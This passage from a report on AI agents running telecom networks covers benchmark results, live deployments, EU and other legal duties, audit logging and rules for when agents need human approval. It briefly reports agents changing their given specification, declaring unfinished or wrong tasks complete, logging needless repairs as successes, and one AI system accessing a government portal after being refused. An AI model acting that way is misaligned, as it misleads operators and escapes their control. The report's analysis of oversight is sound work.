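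Many of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures would have been easy to notice because it ran out of turns. It declared about 76 per cent of the tasks finished, and roughly 4 per cent of those were wrong. Errors in tasks declared finished are more dangerous in a live network, because the agent closes the job and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures of all their agents into four types:

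- Some agents lacked knowledge of a protocol and applied a method that belongs to a different one.
- Some kept checking the network without completing the configuration.
- Some gave up after an unexpected error. With extended reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted 7.9 per cent of tasks without trying to configure anything.
- Some changed the specification. One agent replaced the addresses it had been given with a scheme of its own, which was coherent but wrong for that network.

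An engineer could easily miss the last type of failure, because the configuration looks sensible. The hidden tests may have missed some errors too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes or break connections outside the task.

### A correct diagnosis and a safe repair

Agents are much better at diagnosing faults than at fixing them without breaking something else. The agents in *FaulT-Bench* also proposed repairs, which scored 0.95 on average when the ticket was accurate. However, the judge only compared the text of each proposal with the known remedy, and nobody applied the repairs to check for side effects.

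Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, simulated the network after each repair. Their benchmark, Cornetto, has 231 broken networks with between 20 and 754 nodes. The configurations average 16,100 lines, of which the faults changed less than half a per cent. Each model received the network map, the configuration files and a list of broken requirements, such as "router A must be able to reach this address range". It then had one attempt at a diagnosis and a repair. Two measures describe the result:

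fix score = restored ÷ (restored + still broken + newly broken)

new-fault rate = newly broken ÷ (restored + still broken + newly broken)

Suppose a fault breaks 100 requirements. A repair that restores 60 of them but breaks another 10 has a fix score of 55 per cent and a new-fault rate of 9 per cent. A repair counts as complete only if it restores all the broken requirements without breaking any others.

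| Model | Diagnosis score | Fix score | New-fault rate | Complete repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.8% | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.2% | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.6% | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.1% | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest diagnosis score but completely repaired only about a quarter of the networks. It restored more than its predecessor, GPT-5.1, but also broke more that had been working. An operator choosing a model for repairs might therefore prefer Claude Opus 4.5, which completely repaired almost as many networks and introduced new faults at less than half the rate.

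The complete-repair rates probably understate how well the models would do in everyday work, because about two-thirds of the cases combined two to eight faults and the models had no tools for testing repairs. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) gave models tools for the same benchmark. GPT-5 mini, working in steps but unable to check its repairs, reached a fix score of 45.2 per cent and a new-fault rate of 4.4 per cent. When it could also run a checking program before submitting, the new-fault rate fell to 1.3 per cent, but the fix score also fell, to 40.8 per cent.

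Asadli and colleagues suggest that the checks made the model more cautious. Most operators should welcome this trade, since an incomplete repair leaves a known problem, while a new fault may go unnoticed. But the checking program had an unusual advantage because it tested against the same requirements the researchers used for scoring. An operator has to write its own list of requirements, and a list that omitted emergency calls in each state would not have caught Optus's mistake.

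The mobile industry association GSMA and NVIDIA disagree about whether the models themselves are holding agents back. According to GSMA (2026), leading models still underperform on telecom tasks, and only 16 per cent of the industry's generative AI deployments are in network operations. GSMA launched Open Telco AI in March 2026, with a leaderboard covering seven telecom benchmarks and a Telco Capability Index to track models' progress. NVIDIA, which sells software for building autonomous networks, argues in *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* that model quality is no longer the constraint and that operators need a platform of tools, policy controls and digital twins.

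The Cornetto results suggest that both matter. With the checking program and all the information supplied at the start, GPT-5 mini reached a fix score of 49.1 per cent, better than GPT-5.1 without tools but worse than GPT-5.2. Stronger models have since replaced most of those that led these tests, so current agents probably do better. An operator would still need to test the agent it intends to use. GSMA offers its members a testbed for this, with ten language models and four agents, one of which troubleshoots faults.

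### Results from live networks

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian has been making changes to the radio network in Germany since November 2025. The company built it with Google's Gemini 2.5. One part searches public sources, including social media, for upcoming events. Another monitors nearby antennas and estimates whether they can handle the crowd. A third carries out changes, such as reallocating capacity, and records what happened.

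The agent triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month, according to Geelen in the company's announcement, *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*. During Carnival in February 2026, it checked 611 mobile sites serving about 130 events and adjusted the five that reached peak load. It left the other 606 alone, which is encouraging given how readily the benchmark agents found something to fix.

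Deutsche Telekom measured these results itself, and its baseline is unclear. The later announcement says that managing a major event now takes about a minute instead of hours. Geelen reported that at the launch, the company described an improvement from roughly an hour to a few minutes. Neither figure shows how many of the 100 actions helped customers, were unnecessary, or had to be reversed by engineers.

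Other operators have published results that are further removed from an error rate. The table gives each operator's own figures.

| Operator | What the AI did | Reported result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom | Changed the radio network itself | Major events managed in about a minute | "Hours" |
| Telstra | Moved network applications itself, in a demonstration | Recovery within minutes | Hours of manual work |
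| O2 Telefónica | Adjusted network resources to save energy | Electricity costs of the antenna network down by about 10% | Not specified |
| TPG Telecom | Gave staff diagnoses and recommendations | About 40% less customer churn in the groups involved | Not specified |

techAU's *Telstra reveals AI-powered self-healing network at MWC 2026* (2026) describes a system that detected failing infrastructure in a live telecom cloud and moved critical applications to healthy hardware without human help. The system was a proof of concept, so it is better evidence of speed than of reliability in failures that nobody prepared for.

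O2 Telefónica's energy saving came from AI software separate from NOA, its new language-model assistant. NOA only recommends actions to engineers, according to RCR Wireless News' *O2 Telefónica develops AI assistant for network operations* (2026). TPG Telecom's figure, from iTnews' *TPG Telecom wants customer-triggered AI agents*, measures how many customers left. Customers may have stayed because call-centre staff could now explain the problem, even if some diagnoses were wrong.

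China Unicom's live assessment, described earlier, comes closer to what an operator needs, but only for diagnoses.

### Failures that matter more when an agent acts

An engineer can ignore a wrong recommendation, but an agent with permission to act may carry it out before anybody sees it. *FaulT-Bench* includes a ticket reporting that a gateway dropped out for a few seconds at random, although the gateway was working perfectly. If an agent blamed a harmless setting and restarted the router, it would cause a real outage. The gateway would respond normally afterwards, as it had before, so the agent's own check would pass and the log would record a successful repair. Unnecessary repairs can therefore make an agent's track record look better than it is.

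Out-of-date records can mislead even an agent that reasons well. Suppose the inventory lists a backup link that technicians removed last month. An agent preparing to repair the main link may move its traffic to the backup and cut off a town. The benchmarks hardly test for this, because they give agents a correct map of the network. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)* (2026) quotes Telstra's chief architect, Mark Sanders, as saying that autonomous networks depend on knowing "how much confidence can be placed in the knowledge supporting each decision". Before moving traffic, the agent should test the backup link directly rather than rely on the inventory.

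Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it completes a 20-step task without error only 82 per cent of the time. Agents do correct themselves, but customers may suffer in the meantime. In one run that Liu and colleagues reproduce, an agent had to make one destination unreachable from a particular router. It blocked the wrong router, and the new rule displaced an earlier, correct one. The agent noticed and repaired both problems a few turns later, so it passed every test. In a live network, the wrong router would have been cut off until then.

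Agents in different domains can also undo each other's work. A radio agent might move phones to a neighbouring cell because their connection is slow. A transport agent then detects more traffic on that cell's link and moves some of it to a longer route. This adds delay, so the radio agent moves the phones back and the cycle repeats, even though each agent is responding sensibly to the data it has. In *Beyond self-healing*, Kindiger (2026) argues that autonomous networks must coordinate decisions across the radio, transport, core and cloud domains. There is little evidence on how often such conflicts happen. The benchmarks above tested one agent at a time, and RAN Guardian works only in the radio network. Its successor, MINDR, is designed for several domains, and Deutsche Telekom planned the first production releases for later in 2026.

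An agent may also go beyond its permissions. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, cites an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after being refused. Pearce asks how much autonomy operators can safely give an agent if they cannot prove that it stayed within its limits. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which may make such proof more difficult to obtain.

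### Why a high average score is not enough

An average counts every fault equally, but some wrong repairs do far more damage than others. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 faults, 990 routine and 10 severe. A wrong repair cuts off 1,000 customers for an hour if the fault is routine and a million if it is severe.

| | Routine faults repaired correctly | Severe faults repaired correctly | Overall | Customer-hours lost |
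|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 989 of 990 | 6 of 10 | 99.5% | 4,001,000 |
| Agent B | 980 of 990 | 9 of 10 | 98.9% | 1,010,000 |

Agent A has a better average score than the other agent but does four times as much damage. An operator that looked only at the average would wrongly choose Agent A, and might then let it act alone on severe faults, where it fails 40 per cent of the time.

The Cornetto results suggest this pattern is realistic. Protogeros and colleagues found that repairs got worse as networks grew and, in general, as faults disrupted more of the network's behaviour. When there were several faults at once, models often found some of them and stopped. GPT-5.2 coped with severe disruption better than GPT-5.1, so newer models may narrow the gap. Operators should still measure the failure rate separately for each kind of action and each level of severity.

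### How many trials an operator needs

A record without errors is weak evidence if it is short. If an agent fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that an agent's failure rate is below *p*, an operator needs roughly 3 divided by *p* trials, all without error. An agent with a failure rate of *p* would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing that many trials without an error.

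| Claimed failure rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If RAN Guardian's first 100 actions were all correct, they would support only a claim that it fails less than about 3 per cent of the time. A perfect score on the 480 tasks in *NetConfArena* would support, at best, a claim of a failure rate below about 0.6 per cent. Supporting a claim of less than 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, and about 4,700 if one does.

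A failure rate of one in 1,000 would still mean nearly six wrong actions a day for an agent taking 240 actions an hour, the rate in the earlier staffing example. The same agent would complete 3,000 trials in less than 13 hours, but the operator might learn very little from them. If it puts 3,000 cells to sleep on one quiet night, the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on a night when a stadium is full. Installing the same software on 3,000 identical base stations is closer to one trial than to 3,000, because a defect would probably affect them all.

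Someone also has to notice every failure, including the unnecessary repairs that an agent logs as successes. Replacing the agent's language model means starting the count again.

Operators cannot collect a long enough record for rare actions. An operator that restarts a large core function twice a week would need about 29 years to collect 3,000 trials. It could run thousands of restarts in a simulator, but the results would be evidence of reliability only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the real network.

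## Legal duties of oversight and responsibility for outages

The EU's AI Act does not require a person to approve each change that an AI agent makes to a telecom network. Its oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, and on the European Commission's current reading, most network agents are not high-risk. Operators must still keep their networks secure, report serious outages and carry emergency calls, whether an engineer or an agent made the change.

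### Which network agents are high-risk

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this entry as covering an agent only if a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. Operators of public telecom networks can be identified as critical entities, but the same agent could be high-risk at a large operator and not at a smaller rival.

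The agent must also be a safety component. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the Act's explanatory text, describes a safety component as a system that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety or property, but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Systems used only for cybersecurity don't count.

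In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to change which systems count as safety components. It excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, with no bearing on safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

A fault-repair agent that restores hung base stations is probably not high-risk, because it protects service availability rather than physical safety. The Commission's examples also classify software for managing trouble tickets as not high-risk. The agent would probably be high-risk if it also watched for overheating batteries and shut down equipment before it caught fire. Splitting that job among several agents would not avoid that classification, because the Commission assesses linked agents together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

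The case for excluding an energy-saving agent is even stronger, since its purpose is efficiency. The counterargument is that its failure could endanger health if it switches off the only cell from which somebody could call an ambulance.

A routing agent is the hardest case. The Commission excludes AI that optimises the network, and Recital 55 also points towards exclusion if the network cannot function without the agent. Oddly, this means that the more an operator depends on its routing agent, the weaker the case for regulating it as a safety component. On the other hand, a bad routing change can block emergency calls across a country, and the amended Act does not require physical damage to the network.

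The Commission's examples from other sectors support both readings. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of draft examples, excludes a system that warns electricity controllers of likely outages, partly because it does not act by itself. It includes a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights. A routing agent also acts by itself, but the page's telecom example excludes network optimisation without distinguishing software that acts from software that only advises.

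Under the current draft, all three agents probably fall outside the high-risk class, though the routing agent is the least certain. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, two months before the amendment became law, and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July as the end of the consultation. The guidelines are also not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

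Adding human approval does not by itself take a system out of the Act's high-risk class. The Act does exempt some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but the law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, expects this exemption to be of little use for critical infrastructure, because a system that directly protects the infrastructure does more than a preparatory task.

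### Whether supervision satisfies Article 14

If an agent is high-risk, its provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider may be a vendor, or the operator itself if it builds its own agent. According to the amended text in European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
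- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Supervision without prior approval can meet these requirements. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It requires people to confirm results in advance only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on security cameras, and not for networks. At least two people must verify a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

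The supervision still has to be effective. A veto period too short for a proper review is hard to defend, and a right to reverse the agent's output is of little use once the agent has deleted the only copy of a subscriber database. Approval beforehand may be the only effective oversight for such an action. But rushed approval can also be inadequate, since Article 14 specifically mentions the danger of relying too heavily on recommendations.

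Operators that use a high-risk system have their own duties under Article 26, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior engineer who needs a manager's permission to stop the system would probably not qualify.

The amendment postponed these duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A privately run operator's agent that is already in service by that date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, which gives suppliers a reason to release agents early. The amendment does not settle whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant change. An operator would be unwise to assume it doesn't, since a new model can make different mistakes.

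### Security and incident reporting

The European Union (2022) applies its cybersecurity directive, NIS2, to providers of public telecom networks and services, whatever their size. The directive's definition of an incident includes any event that compromises the availability of a service, not only attacks, so an agent's faulty routing change can qualify.

Article 21 of NIS2 requires operators to manage risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers. This covers AI agents with permission to change the core network and the companies that supply their language models. Senior managers must approve the security measures and oversee their implementation, and member states must make it possible to hold these managers liable for breaches.

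Article 23 sets the timetable for reporting a significant incident:

| Deadline | What the operator must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware of it | An early warning, including whether it suspects a malicious act |
| 72 hours after becoming aware of it | An initial assessment of severity and impact |
| One month after the 72-hour report | A final report with the likely root cause |

The first deadline could be hard to meet after an agent's mistake. An agent that changes hundreds of settings for no obvious reason may be malfunctioning, or an intruder may have taken control of it. Engineers need records that help them tell the difference within a day. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause of its outage, even though only its own staff had been making changes.

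A telecom operator identified as a critical entity takes on few extra duties, although the identification matters for the AI Act. Article 8 of the resilience directive (SpringLex, *Critical entities in the banking, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure sectors*, 2022) exempts digital infrastructure from most of its provisions. Member states may still set stricter national rules.

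### Emergency calls

The worst harm a network agent can do is cut off emergency calls, and the rules on those calls address it more directly than the AI Act does. The European Electronic Communications Code, the EU's main telecoms law, requires member states to ensure that providers of voice services take all necessary measures for uninterrupted access to emergency services. The duty concerns the result, so it applies whether a person or an agent closed the wrong gateway.

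In the United States, the rules in force when AT&T's network failed in 2024 required mobile operators to transmit all 911 calls to an emergency call centre. They also had to notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering an outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and potentially affected 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 users for half an hour. An agent that restores service in 20 minutes could therefore keep an outage below the reporting threshold, but the duty to transmit 911 calls would still apply.

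Australian operators must give callers access to the emergency number, Triple Zero. After a significant outage, they must also arrange welfare checks on people whose emergency calls failed, even if they have restored the network. They need to know who tried to call, so an AI agent that clears a failed system's records while restarting it could make the checks impossible.

In November 2024, the regulator ACMA announced that Optus had paid penalties of more than A$12 million for failing in both duties over a national outage a year earlier. The company had failed to provide emergency access to 2,145 people and had not carried out 369 welfare checks. The breaches were these failures, not the technical mistake that brought down the network. An operator could not answer such a charge by showing that its agent usually makes good decisions.

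### Who answers for an agent's mistake

The NGMN Alliance says operators are accountable for all actions their agents initiate. When Fierce Network asked who is liable if AI causes an outage, Nokia and Ericsson said it depends on how the operator deployed the agent, the commercial agreements, the authority the agent had, the applicable law and the facts of the incident.

An operator can be accountable to its regulator and customers while a supplier is liable to the operator. The regulator normally pursues the company that owes the public duty. Australia's regulator, ACMA, took Optus to court over the 2025 outage, although Optus's contractor Nokia had isolated a gateway. Whether Optus can recover any money from Nokia depends largely on their contract.

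How much a vendor pays for an outage can depend more on its contract than on whether it was at fault. Suppose a vendor's agent causes an outage that costs an operator €40 million, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at €5 million. Even if the vendor was entirely at fault, the operator bears the other €35 million unless the law overrides the cap. Vendors have an interest in describing liability as a matter for contracts, since they help write them. An operator that gives an agent more autonomy without renegotiating the cap takes on most of the added risk.

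The company that supplies the language model may have a contract only with the vendor that built the agent, not with the operator. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Under the amendment, authorities can fine companies that breach this requirement. If network agents are not high-risk, the operator has to negotiate for the same information.

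The EU's new Product Liability Directive may soon give injured customers another route to compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer for death, injury and some other losses without proving negligence, but they must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Proving causation could be very hard after a failed emergency call, because a court would have to decide whether an ambulance would have arrived in time. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so an operator can't use it to recover its own losses.

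### What an audit log must record

Nokia and Ericsson both told Fierce Network that operators need audit trails showing what an agent did, why, and under what authority. Those trails are a good minimum, but dividing responsibility among several companies takes more detailed records. The table sets out a practical log that goes further than any single law discussed here requires.

| What the log records | Question it helps to answer |
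|---|---|
| Versions of the agent, its language model and its tools | Did a supplier's update change the agent's behaviour? |
| The agent's permissions, who granted them and the policy in force | Did the agent have authority to act? |
| The alarms, measurements and inventory records it read | Was the operator's own data wrong? |
| The exact request an engineer saw, the reply and the time taken | Did a person approve this action, and could they have checked it? |
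| The commands sent, the old settings and the equipment's responses | What changed, and could the operator reverse it? |
| Later alerts and any attempts to intervene | When could somebody have stopped the damage? |

In the earlier example, an agent moves a town's traffic to a backup link that no longer exists. If the inventory still listed the link, the error was in the operator's records, though the vendor may share the blame if it had promised that the agent would test links before using them. If the inventory was correct and the agent misread it, the operator has a stronger claim against the vendor. If the model provider had replaced the model the night before without notice, the vendor may have a claim against the provider. An investigator could not distinguish these cases using a log that recorded only "traffic moved to backup link".

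The reason for an action is the hardest part to record. A language model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what produced its decision. The log should include the explanation, but the data the agent read and the commands it sent are better evidence.

The agent must not be able to alter or delete its own log, and engineers must be able to reach the log when the main network is down. Clocks need to agree across systems, because a difference of a few seconds can make an alarm appear to precede the change that caused it. The AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is too short for most disputes. ACMA's case over the September 2025 outage began in 2026, and an operator that had deleted its records after six months could have lost the evidence it needed against its contractor.

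## Choosing the degree of autonomy for each action

EU law lets most operators decide which of an agent's actions need approval. Approval makes sense when it prevents more harm than the delay causes. This depends on the action as well as the agent, so an operator can reasonably let an agent restart a base station by itself but require approval before the same agent changes the core network's routing.

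### When approval pays

The rule below is this reference's own illustration, not an industry standard. It uses five quantities for each kind of action:

- *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that an approver catches a wrong action.
- *H* is the harm from a wrong action, including any that remains after somebody undoes it.
- *W* is the cost of waiting for an answer.
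- *k* is the cost of the review itself.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × H. If it asks first, approvers stop a proportion *d* of the wrong actions, so the loss falls to p × (1 − d) × H. But every action, right or wrong, now also costs W + k. Approval therefore pays when:

p × d × H > W + k

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed a similar test for whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test considers how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how much harm those errors would do, and how common failures are.

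*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the share of an agent's actions that should go unreviewed. If errors don't spread, that share is zero when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and 100% otherwise. The formula treats reviewed actions as harmless, so it leaves out the errors that approvers miss.

### Three cases in customer-minutes

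A customer-minute is one customer without service for one minute. To put reviews in the same unit, suppose the operator values a minute of an engineer's time at 100 customer-minutes, so a six-minute review counts as 600 customer-minutes. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Restarting a cell function | Planned core routing change | Urgent core repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong (p) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
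| Chance an approver catches it (d) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 or 0.1 |
| Harm if wrong (H) | 10,000 | 6 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Harm that approval prevents (p × d × H) | 210 | 30 million | 36 million or 6 million |
| Cost of waiting (W) | 20,000 | Near 0 | 10 million |
| Cost of review (k) | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Better choice | Let the agent act | Require approval | Approval at 0.6, but not at 0.1 |

In the first case, the software for one cell has hung and 1,000 customers have no service. An approver would take 20 minutes to answer, and a wrong restart would add ten minutes to the outage. Even an approver who caught every error would prevent only 300 customer-minutes of lost service on average, while the wait would add 20,000. Even if the answer came instantly, the review would cost more than it saved.

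The routing change could cut off 10 million customers for ten hours. The operator planned it weeks ago, so a short wait would do almost no harm. Having engineers approve it would be worthwhile even if they caught only one error in 1,000.

It is much harder to decide whether the urgent repair should need approval. A million customers are already without service, and approval would take ten minutes. A wrong repair would cut off 10 million people for two hours. Approval is worthwhile only if engineers catch more than about 17 per cent of wrong repairs. An engineer who has followed the outage from the start might manage that, but one who has just woken up to a long queue of requests might not.

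The three cases also affect each other. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that reviews can get worse when requests are too frequent, so letting the agent restart cells on its own could raise *d* for the core repair.

Delaying planned work can do harm. Vodafone's *Self-Optimizing Autonomous Networks*, a paper written with Google Cloud and TM Forum, describes a "fragility trap" in which operators make fewer changes because changes cause most outages, and so leave inefficiencies in place. Delaying a routing change by a day may be harmless, but delaying a security fix by a month could do serious harm.

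### When approvers reject correct actions

Approvers also make the opposite mistake. Let *r* be the chance that an approver rejects a correct action, and *C* the cost of doing without it. Approval then pays when:

p × d × H > W + k + (1 − p) × r × C

Suppose that rejecting a correct core repair leaves the million customers without service for another hour, a loss of 60 million customer-minutes. If approvers reject 5 per cent of correct repairs, approval adds about 2.9 million lost customer-minutes per proposed repair on average, and approvers need to catch about 21 per cent of wrong repairs, instead of 17, for approval to reduce the total loss. If they reject half of the correct repairs, approval increases the total loss even when they catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones. An operator that measures only how many errors its approvers catch would miss this problem, because an approver who rejects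 everything catches every error.

### Reversibility and blast radius

Engineers can estimate much of *H* before anything goes wrong, from how many customers an action can affect (its blast radius) and how easily the operator can undo it. The table gives a default arrangement for each kind of action based on these two factors. The defaults apply when a few minutes' delay matters little compared with the possible harm, so urgent repairs still need the full calculation.

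| | One site | A city or region | Most of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to undo, with little harm left | Act within policy limits, such as when tuning a cell | Live monitoring with a stop control, such as when retuning a city's cells in batches | Approval of the plan, then live monitoring of each batch, such as for new energy-saving settings |
| Slow to undo, or customers lose service meanwhile | Act within policy limits, such as when restarting a base station | Approval, or a veto period if the action is urgent, such as when upgrading a city's software | Approval, such as for restarting a large core function |
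| Impossible to undo, or may lock engineers out | Approval, such as for erasing a site's fault logs | Approval after testing a backup, such as for deleting a region's customer records | Make the action smaller or reversible first, then require approval, such as for changing core routing |

Actions in the bottom-right cell require more than approval because approvers miss errors. In the planned routing change, approval halves the expected loss from 60 million customer-minutes to 30 million. If the routers instead restored the old settings automatically after ten minutes, a wrong change would result in the loss of 100 million customer-minutes rather than 6 billion, and the expected loss would be 1 million without any approver. Using both would reduce it to 500,000. The estimates for automatic restoration assume that service returns as soon as the old settings are restored, which may not happen,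 as AT&T's ten hours of congestion show.

An operator can also reduce the number of customers at risk by changing one region's routers at a time, as long as errors can't spread between regions.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends building these protections into the actions themselves. Agents would get a library of reversible, high-level actions with conditions that software can check, instead of broader command-line access. For example, an agent might be allowed to move one town's traffic to a tested backup link for ten minutes but have no general permission to edit routes. The survey predicts that greater authority will come through many narrow permissions like this one rather than through one agent that can do everything.

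Some actions, such as destroying the last copy of SIM card keys, can't be made small or reversible. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detection and rollback are never enough when harm is both irreversible and greater than the organisation can tolerate. The organisation must either withhold the permission from the agent or send the action through a separate system with its own authorisation. The paper is about finance, but its argument applies equally well to SIM card keys.

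### How published schemes sort actions

Operators, vendors and standards bodies have proposed several ways to sort actions by risk. The most detailed one for networks is in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Palin, 2026). Smith and Palin, who work for the network software company Arrcus, submitted the framework to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but it is an individual draft and not an agreed standard.

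Smith and Palin give every action a risk level. Low-risk actions, such as clearing a counter, have no lasting effect. Medium-risk actions, such as switching an interface off and on, cause a temporary disruption. High-risk actions, such as changing the weight that routers assign to a link, cause major disruption or a permanent change. By default, the agent may take low- and medium-risk actions alone but must ask a person about high-risk ones.

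Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, use a score instead of categories:

risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

Novelty measures how different the change is from ones known to be safe, and coverage measures how well tests exercise the parts the change touches. The operator sets the weights α, β and γ. An agent may act only if the score is below a limit and the change passes separate policy and correctness checks.

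Two other schemes are more general. Vodafone (2026) wants human approval for "major network changes". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, covers agents in every industry. The table compares both with the schemes from earlier sections.

| Scheme | What determines the risk | When people are involved |
|---|---|---|
| NGMN Alliance | A risk assessment of each repair | In or on the loop for high-risk steps |
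| Kalia, Omantel | Blast radius | People make high-risk core changes; the agent only advises |
| Vodafone | Size of the change | Approval of major changes |
| Smith and Palin | Disruption and permanence | Approval of high-risk actions; some actions banned outright |
| Bilal and colleagues | Blast radius, novelty and test coverage | When the score is too high or a check fails |
| IMDA | Scope, reversibility and autonomy | Approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions |

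All six would let an agent tune a single cell before letting it change core routing, consistent with the reversibility table. They also suggest that the low average autonomy score for change management (1.9) may partly reflect sensible caution.

The NGMN Alliance does not specify when a high-risk step needs approval and when supervision is enough. The calculation above can help engineers decide. They should approve a step beforehand if waiting does little harm and they can check the step properly. Supervision is better if waiting would do a lot of harm and they can stop or undo the step in time.

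Omantel's approach is stricter than requiring approval because people also carry out the high-risk changes. This limits what a faulty agent can do, but it means people can again mistype commands or miss steps. Letting software execute the exact commands an engineer has approved may be safer.

Smith and Palin prefer inaction when the agent is uncertain, because a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one. This is a sensible default, but it would be a poor rule for every action because the expected harm also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If a wrong repair does ten times as much harm as waiting but happens once in 100 attempts, acting autonomously does a tenth as much harm on average as waiting.

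Another problem is that these levels reflect the type of action more than where in the network it happens. Restarting a routing session has the same label whether the session serves a small office or carries a region's emergency calls. Operators can partly correct this by listing critical equipment that the agent may never touch.

Bilal and colleagues propose a score that is a weighted sum of blast radius, novelty and lack of test coverage, so a familiar, well-tested change can look safe even if it could cut off a country. With equal weights and each factor scaled from 0 to 1, a routine core routing change with a blast radius of 0.9, no novelty and full test coverage scores 0.30. An unusual setting on one small cell, with a blast radius of 0.01, novelty of 0.5 and test coverage of 0.6, scores about the same. Bilal and colleagues present the score as a template for operators to calibrate,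 and any operator that uses it should also set a separate limit on blast radius.

The criteria in the table also omit how often approvers catch errors, so a scheme can require approval for an action even when nobody has time to review it. IMDA does recommend monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. Approval also doesn't guarantee low risk. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), the actions of a fully autonomous agent that can only read data are less risky than those of an agent that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. Similarly, a "supervised" routing agent may pose more risk to an operator than an unsupervised agent that only reads alarms.

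### How an agent earns autonomy

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that they earn autonomy instead of starting with it. The NGMN Alliance proposes a trust score based on measures such as the accuracy of decisions, the success rate of changes and the number of false alarms. A practical sequence for one kind of action could have four stages:

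| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Proposes actions that nobody carries out | Proposals match what worked, including cases where no action was needed |
| Supervised mode | Acts after approval | Few wrong proposals, and tests show that reviewers catch errors |
| Limited scope | Acts alone at a few sites, with an hourly limit | A failure rate low enough for the possible harm |
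| Wider scope | Acts alone at more sites | A good record in storms, crowds and software upgrades |

Shadow running puts no customers at risk, but if the agent proposes a different repair from the engineer's and the engineer's works, nobody learns whether the agent's would have worked too. The operator can test the agent's repair in a digital twin or ask a second engineer about it. Smith and Palin make a dry-run mode the default and require an operator to change two separate settings before the agent can act, which makes it harder to give the agent control by accident.

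The same rule shows how reliable the agent must become before acting alone is the better choice. Its failure rate must fall below:

p = (W + k) ÷ (d × H)

The table applies this to the planned routing change, with *W* = 0, *k* = 600 and *d* = 0.5. The last column uses the earlier calculation of error-free trials, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Version of the routing change | Harm if wrong | Failure rate must be below | Error-free trials needed |
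|---|---|---|---|
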